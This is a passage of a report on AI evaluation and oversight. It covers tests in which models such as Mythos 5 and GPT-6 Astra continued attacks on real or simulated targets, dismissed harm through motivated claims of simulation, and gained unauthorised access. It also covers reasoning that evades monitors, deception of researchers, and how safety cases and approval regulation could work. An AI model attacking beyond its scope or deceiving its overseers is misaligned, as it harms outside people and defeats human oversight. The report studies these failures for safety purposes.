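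After about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These figures include preparations as well as completed attacks, and even after 25 attacks in 25 runs, Mythos 5 might still hold back up to about one time in nine, at 95% confidence. A developer would also normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, where the model might be more likely to follow it. Even so, an honest mistake about the target is an unlikely explanation, because correcting it changed the model's answers but left its actions much the same.

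Other models also acted against their own answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model can therefore look better in a test that asks it to judge a situation than in one that has it do the work.

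### Excuses that look like awareness

The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use Claude to write code. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

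Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it reached convenient false conclusions along the way, but they didn't have access to the details of its training.

If they are right, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is an unreliable sign of evaluation awareness, because the model may instead have found an excuse to carry on. Mythos 5 went too far in trying to succeed, which is almost the opposite of sandbagging.

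A model can also have good reason to mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Models also make this mistake in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation during real use inside the company. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real.

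### Did newer models improve?

To see how widespread the problem was, AISI invented 100 hacking challenges and tested eight models on them in Petri, using another model to simulate the outside world. Each challenge had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated.

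| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
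| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

OpenAI's models got worse with each release, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. The researchers think growing ability may partly explain this, because a more capable model can overcome obstacles that stopped its predecessor. If a model gets a clean result only because obstacles stopped it, that result is a poor reason to trust the next model.

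Awareness of being tested can distort such results in either direction. The test may overstate the risk if the model attacks more readily because it thinks its target is fake, or understate it if the model behaves better because it thinks the testers are checking its conduct. Astra's 32% may be too high for the first reason, although the attacks still broke its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the same increase over earlier OpenAI models in tests run before Astra's release.

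The second kind of error could affect the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models mentioned the possibility much more often. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, since the models may have become better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

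A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did:

0.3% = 60% × (share of runs in which the test goes unrecognised)

The share comes to 0.5%, so Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the test, and hold back because of it, in 99.5% of runs. That is conceivable, because GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every traditional test when asked. But recognising a test when asked directly is much easier than noticing it unprompted.

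Anthropic has measured a quantity closer to the one needed for the calculation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) describes how the company examined its models' internal activity during automated audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.1 scored 6 or more in 35% of transcripts, far below 99.5%. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

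The figure rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2, the highest among Anthropic's recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The choice might be a refusal to do harm, or as minor as a remark that the situation looks artificial. Readers of the system card can't tell how far to adjust its other results.

### Reading a model's reasoning

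Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives testers evidence that a score can't provide. AISI learned from this reasoning that GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had stopped for different reasons, and the researchers considered it crucial to understanding the July incident. But written reasoning can fail as evidence in several ways.

A model's reasoning may not mention the harm at all. In runs where models continued the attack on the maintainer, their reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. A monitor searching for such thoughts would have missed many of the attacks.

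A model's invalid reasoning may also make harm look acceptable to a monitor that relies on the model's account of the situation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model had used invalid reasoning to justify its actions.

Both problems could get worse. Williams and colleagues think the reasoning of today's models generally shows their intentions, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

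A model's written reasoning is therefore more useful for confirming a problem than for ruling one out. Testers need to check the reasoning against what the model did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran.

### Does longer testing help?

Repeating a test that the model recognises adds little, because the extra runs only narrow the confidence bound on how the model behaves in that test. They can't show whether it behaves the same way elsewhere.

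Extra time helps most when elicitation is weak, because testers can give the model more turns, better tools and several attempts. Longer tasks can also reveal bad behaviour that short ones miss. As Mythos 5 continued its attack, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. A test that ended after a few steps might have stopped before the model's judgement got worse.

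Some behaviour may appear only in real work. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring. A longer review might have caught some of this behaviour, but only if Anthropic had filled the time with long tasks on connected systems.

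More realistic tests are harder to build than longer ones. AISI's July test was realistic because it used the real internet, but this also meant that real people became targets. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and the simulations that replaced it are safer but easier for models to recognise as tests, as Astra's results show. Replayed conversations avoid most of this problem, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Testing dangerous situations still requires realistic simulations.

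Experiments that change one thing at a time can be small. AISI replayed the July incident with 225 runs per model and answered a question that thousands of repeats of the original test would have left open. The replay needed a real transcript to start from. AISI and Anthropic shared their transcripts with each other, and AISI is giving METR access for an independent review.

Old transcripts can also contain failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch containing a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Because of the incidents already disclosed, it no longer rated the risk from misalignment as very low when it released Fable 5.1.

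## Who can check that a model is ready?

Outsiders can check a claim that a model is ready only if they know what the developer means by "ready". The developer may mean that it has run enough tests to be confident that the model fails less often than a stated limit in a stated use. It may mean that testers have kept looking for failures and are finding fewer new ones. Or it may mean that critics can't refute its *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

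### Meeting a target with confidence

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital records, shows how a system can reach a target and still not qualify. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence cut-off were accepted automatically, and the rest went to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. The target was for the system and the reviewer together to get 76% of cases right.

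The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's cut-off, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of the final test cases to the reviewer, and its estimated success rate was 76.2%, just above the 76% target. GLM-5.2 did not qualify because the 95% lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so its true success rate could easily have been below the target.

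Better reviewers could not have made GLM-5.2 pass. They would have seen only 41 of the 375 cases, so even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound by about one percentage point. More cases might have helped, but halving the gap between an estimate and its bound takes about four times as many cases. If the estimate had stayed at 76.2%, GLM-5.2 would have needed roughly 100,000 cases to pass. With the original 375, sending 32% of them to the reviewer would have been enough.

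The other 15 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to the reviewer, so its pass is not evidence about the model itself. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better. Readiness in this sense has to be measured for a model together with its safeguards, because a score for the model alone would not have shown this difference.

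An outsider also has to check that nobody tuned the system to the final test. The researchers used the first half of the cases to choose cut-offs that beat the target by five points. Across a range of targets, 95% of these cut-offs qualified on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin. If a developer changes the cut-off after seeing the final results, it needs a fresh set of cases. If it materially changes the model, its tools or the kind of case, it has to repeat the whole procedure.

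The 90% assumed for reviewers is the study's least supported number, since nobody measured it, and a hospital would probably want much more than 76%. But the same rule can be applied to safety. A developer would set a limit on failures instead of a target for successes, and the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would have to fall below that limit. For severe failures, the main difficulty would be running enough tests.

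### Running out of new failures

Suppose testers find 40 new failures in one week, 20 in the next and 10 in the third. If the number keeps halving, they will find 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, which adds up to about 10 more:

remaining ≈ last week's count × r ÷ (1 − r) = 10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 10

Here r is each week's count divided by the previous week's. The pattern fits a model that began with 80 failures, each with a 50% chance of being found in any week. A developer could set a stopping rule in advance, such as testing until the estimate falls below two.

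The estimate is easy to get wrong, most simply when testers work fewer hours each week. Suppose they found 40 failures in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If they worked 400, 200 and 100 hours in those weeks, they found one failure every ten hours throughout, and there is no sign that failures are running out. A chart of failures per week would look the same if the hours had stayed constant and failures had become harder to find, so it means little without the hours.

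Chance also affects the estimate when the counts are small. The third week's count could easily have been 6 or 14 instead of 10. A steady percentage decline from 40 to 6 implies about 4 remaining failures, while one from 40 to 14 implies about 20.

The formula can miss failures that are hard to find. Suppose the model has the same 80 easy failures and also 200 hard ones, each with a 1% chance of discovery in a week. The testers would then find about 42, 22 and 12 failures each week, almost the same as without the hard ones. The formula would estimate that about 14 failures remain, when 204 do.

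Testers may also have stopped looking in new places. If they spent all three weeks on English conversations, the curve shows that they are running out of failures in English, and testing in Swahili or with a new tool could raise the count again. SecureBio's DNA-screening test found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, only weeks before release. Repairs cause a similar problem because each one may introduce new failures.

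An outside team can check the developer's progress in finding failures if the developer shares its list of known ones. Suppose the list has 70 entries and the outsiders, working independently, find 10 failures. If 9 of the 10 are already on the list, it is probably about 90% complete, with about 8 failures missing. If only 3 are on it, the same calculation suggests that about 160 are missing. An estimate based on ten failures is rough, and it will be too optimistic if both teams looked in the same obvious places. Still, this check tests the developer's claim directly without requiring the outsiders to repeat months of work.

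Like the Good-Turing estimate, these counts don't distinguish severe failures from minor ones. A developer would need a separate curve for severe failures, but there may be too few of them to draw one.

### An argument that survives challenge

Developers can't measure catastrophic risks by waiting for failures and counting them, so they have to argue from indirect evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. An *inability argument* holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing, a *control argument* holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, and an *alignment argument* holds that the model is unlikely to try.

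METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 relied mainly on evidence of what the model could not do. METR measured the model's abilities and then had to rule out misleadingly low results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence in the results, though this step depended on OpenAI's word.

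As models improve, developers become less able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. While testing Astra before release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level. This wording sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to plan for an ability unless it can show that the model lacks it. It also meant that OpenAI needed an argument that didn't rely on Astra lacking the ability.

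Arranged as a safety case, OpenAI's published reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra form a control argument:

1. Astra may be able to carry out severe cyberattacks, so safety depends on the safeguards.
2. The model itself refuses most attempts to get such help.
3. Filters and monitors around the model catch much of what it doesn't refuse, and OpenAI has improved their ability to use context from several conversations.
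4. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk meet stricter refusals and broader monitoring.
5. Red-teamers attacked all of this, OpenAI fixed what they found, and four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity.
6. The remaining risk of severe harm is therefore low enough for a public launch.

The weakest step is from the fifth claim to the sixth. Testers found no severe jailbreak in a limited time, but attackers may still find one because they have months and share what works. OpenAI's own search for new jailbreak methods did find some that got the model to help write exploits. To accept this step, a reader would need to know how many new jailbreaks testers found per unit of effort as the launch approached, and how often the same testers succeed against a model with known weaknesses. The fourth claim also has a gap, because a careful attacker with a new account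 may look like any other customer.

A critic also needs to know how much risk the developer will accept. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not technically hard to fix.

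These scores measure companies' written promises, not their actions, and the benchmark came from earlier work by SaferAI's own staff. Companies have revised their frameworks since. But the finding about tolerances also applies to OpenAI's case for Astra, which set no maximum failure rate that a critic could test.

A good safety case would include the other two kinds of evidence, using a confidence bound to support one step of the argument and a record of discoveries to support another. A written argument alone is the easiest of the three tests to pass, because the developer can choose who critiques it.

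### When is a test good enough?

All three kinds of evidence depend on tests, which can themselves be flawed. A mature test gives similar results when repeated, produces scores that match what happens in real use, and is hard enough to separate one model from the next.

A few runs of a test often establish little. In spring 2026 AISI had models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so the apparent doubling is weak evidence that the later one was better.

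Two good testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no success against fully hardened targets, but AISI later saw the model break into a hardened network every time. Both can be right, since the targets differed and AISI's network had no human defenders. However, someone who read only one report would misjudge how well strong defences stop the model.

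Few safety tests have been checked against real outcomes. OpenAI's test using replayed conversations is an exception. Tests for catastrophic risks have almost no real outcomes to be compared with, so testers have to rely on milder incidents and judge whether the test measures what it appears to.

METR's *time horizon* shows how hard the last question is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

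Outsiders need to be able to check the evaluators' work too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because METR holds the data.

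### Tests that models outgrow

Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved, is the clearest recent case of a test that was too easy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "a lot longer".

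| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test separated Sol from its successor perfectly, but the successor reached the maximum score, so the test can't register higher success rates. With 95% confidence, GPT-6 Astra succeeds at least 76% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra at least 78%, so the success rates can't show which is better. Time and cost still can, since the newer model needed little more than a third as long. None of these results measures how much harder a network either model could break into.

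This test also would have given a developer no warning, because Sol failed every time and the next model succeeded every time. A test with stages or partial scores is more useful because it shows a model's progress before the model fully succeeds.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that a new test usually still has faults. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result may overstate how well they would do against the network as AISI designed it. AISI needed real runs to find the error, and the models will already have solved a version of the network by the time AISI corrects it.

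Rebuilding a test with new material can restore some of its difficulty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39% on the rebuilt version. The lower score leaves room to measure a successor. The drop doesn't show how much of the 100% came from memory, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

Harder tests cost more to make. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) noted that most of its original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work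 and cost more than $1 million. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon would pass 32 hours in about a month. Because a model with a 32-hour horizon would still fail about half of the tasks, they would stay useful after that, but probably for months rather than years.

METR also tried tasks that need judgement and have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations too, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks still separate models from people, but the scores depend on the opinions of a few experts, so they are harder to reproduce. The result on evaluation design also means that testers can't yet rely on models to build harder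 tests.

### Access and secrecy

An outside tester can check only what the developer lets it see. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examine plans for an American standards body and point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester that embarrasses a developer therefore has no guarantee of seeing its next model.

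*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The outside tests of recent models, done in three days to three weeks, look closest to the lowest level. The paper also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a less ambitious standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

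An evaluator given deeper access may not be able to publish what it learns. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

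METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. This is much better than a report with undisclosed omissions. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently, and the public can't judge who would be right. Giving a second group the same access would be a better check than publishing a few more paragraphs.

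Some secrecy protects the public. Publishing a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw is dangerous, and developers can train their models on test questions that become public. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If its findings became classified, the body could turn into an arm of the intelligence services, and allies and the public would have less reason to trust it.

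### Money and expertise

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied them free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator that needs the developer's credits can't easily continue if the developer stops supplying them, and a related model might overlook or excuse the same behaviour. These risks don't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI.

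Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare paid evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose products they rated. FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed body, requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but critics still worry that the public members' interests shift over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would use only money from outside the industry to fund the writing of standards that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. This would keep developers from buying a lenient definition, but someone would still have to pay evaluators for each test.

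Expertise may be harder to find than money. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000 at the median price, but specialists took five months to build the network. Many people who can do such work are employed by AI companies or soon will be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, studies how California should carry out its AI law SB 53, which leaves companies to design their own safety practices and has the state check them. According to the report's notes, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI, all after finishing their work on it. These moves show how small the pool is from which companies, critics and government all recruit.

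The Carnegie report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation, so the "verify" half of the policy is still some way behind the "trust" half. The state has begun to build them. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. California has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations under SB 813. If developers keep replacing their best models about every ten weeks, they could release five more generations before then.

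The value of an outside check also depends on what the outsider is asked to assess. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims and add expertise "where appropriate". *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explores a different task, assessing whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review could catch a skipped test or a missing signature, but it can't establish that a model is ready if the framework only commits the company to what it "may consider". Stelling and colleagues found wording like this in most of the frameworks.

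### What an outsider needs to see

The checklist below sets out what someone would need in order to confirm that a model is ready. The last column describes usual practice with recent models, and individual developers sometimes do better.

| What the outsider needs | What it allows them to check | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim: which failure, which use, what limit and what confidence | Whether there is anything to confirm | Usually missing |
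| The version tested, the version released and every change between them | Whether the results apply to the released model | Partly disclosed |
| The launch safeguards, with the means to switch them on and off | Whether safety comes from the model or its filters | Selected testers only, often late |
| Test cases, counts of runs and failures, and instructions for graders | Confidence bounds, repeated cases and missed failures | Scores published, most of the rest **withheld** |
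| Known failures by date, with the hours spent finding them | Whether new failures are really running out | **Withheld** |
| The model's full reasoning and record of actions | Cheating, sandbagging and awareness of the test | **Withheld** from the public, selected testers only |
| A sample of real use, with private details removed | Whether the tests resemble what users do | **Withheld** |
| The same tests on the previous model and on one known to be unsafe | Whether the model got worse and whether the tests can detect danger | First often published, second rarely |
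| The full safety argument, including internal objections | The weakest step | Summary published, internal reports **withheld** |
| Who paid the evaluator, how long it had and what the developer could cut | How independent the evaluator was | Sometimes disclosed |

Developers could publish the exact claim, the list of changes and the evaluator's terms at little risk, because none would help an attacker or reveal much to a competitor. Most of the withheld items are more sensitive, but a developer could show them to two evaluators in confidence and let each publish its own conclusion.

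## Should release depend on outside approval?

Even if an outsider saw everything on that checklist and published a damning conclusion, the developer could still release the model. Under *approval regulation*, the developer would need a regulator's permission. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a system in which the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

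Proposals for outside approval are usually modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The White House order signed in June made testing voluntary instead. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval again in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

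### How drug approval works

A new drug reaches more people, or sicker people, only as the evidence builds up:

1. The company tests the drug on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people.
2. In Phase I trials, it looks for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease.
3. In Phase II and III trials, it gives the drug to patients to learn whether it is safe and whether it works.
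4. The company submits its results, and FDA experts usually take six to ten months to decide.
5. After approval, the FDA often requires further (Phase IV) trials. It also collects reports of harm, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

Under a 1906 law, the US government could act only against medicines already on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, attributes the change in this law to a poisoning in 1937. A company had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. A year later Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and also required proof that the drug worked.

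Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with their regulator, because their newest products earn the most and each one needs that regulator's approval. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so they would have at least as strong a reason if their releases also needed a regulator's approval.

### The case for a gate

The argument for applying this system to AI has four premises:

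- A model can cause severe harm.
- Developers gain from speed, so they will sometimes release a model too early.
- Tests can reveal the danger before release.
- A regulator can judge the results and enforce its decision.

The strongest evidence for the first premise concerns cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, although this shows ability rather than actual harm. In one respect, the case for outside approval is stronger for AI models than for drugs, because a drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, while a model that helps hackers endangers people who never chose to use it. Customers therefore can't protect the public by choosing safer products.

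For the second premise, *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to rush tests to meet a launch date. But OpenAI has also held a model back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

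So a developer's own release gate can work without a regulator. However, an assistant that ignores instructions is also a bad product, which gives a developer a commercial reason to hold it back, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after the reports. Holding back a model that customers love and that endangers only other people would be harder, and the cancellation is weak evidence of what a developer would do in that case.

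Carpenter and Ezell think the comparison with drugs may be weakest on the third premise. Drug testers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and their trials are large enough to measure how often it happens. AI has no established warning signs of catastrophe, and some of its dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial firms went through before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

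But the premise doesn't have to hold for every danger. SecureBio's DNA-screening test, for example, would have given a regulator grounds to refuse the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though a pass would have shown little about other risks. This supports letting a regulator block release over specific dangers that have good tests, but not having it certify that a model is safe.

The fourth premise depends partly on staff and access. Drug trials take place in hospitals, where many outsiders can see them, but a developer can test a model privately on its own computers. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no comparable workforce. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its demands. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

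A regulator also has to know what it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients, but a model's risks can change with more training, new tools or different filters. Other companies that build products on the model may make some of these changes themselves. Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes, but requiring it only for new flagship models would let a developer get round the rule with a series of small updates.

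Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century. They also recognise that waiting is a problem because the first severe harm from AI might be very hard to recover from.

### A worked design

*Certified Safe* bases its design mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would make a decision at every stage of a model's life:

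| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The computing power it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Design, timetable, forecasts of ability, security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from checkpoints, a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must achieve |
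| Final tests | Results, and arguments based on them | Whether the model may be deployed, and for what uses |
| After deployment | Incident reports, repeated tests | Whether to suspend or revoke approval |

The most important document is the *certification basis*, a list of requirements that the developer and regulator agree on before the final tests. Agreeing on them first would stop a developer from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results. Aviation requirements can be exact. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

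The proposal doesn't include such a list for AI, so it establishes who would decide and when, but not what standard they would apply. The items would have to be specific, testable and together sufficient to show that a model is ready. The proposal describes both writing them and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges, meaning that each needs much more work before approval regulation can succeed.

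The regulator would have full access to the model, run private tests and secretly choose some of the developer's tests to repeat. This is a response to real cases of cheating, such as Volkswagen fitting 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly submit one model and deploy another, or train a model to hide an ability unless someone enters a password.

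The proposal assumed that a developer would produce a new generation of models every one or two years. Flagship models now come out about ten weeks apart, so a review as long as the FDA's would span at least two release cycles. To save time, the proposal would have officials plan the final tests while the model is still training and check results as they arrive.

Only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would need certification, which would have excluded every model available in mid-2024. This limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion weights could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed limit would eventually miss dangerous models, but lowering it would bring in more applications than the regulator could handle.

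### What would delay cost?

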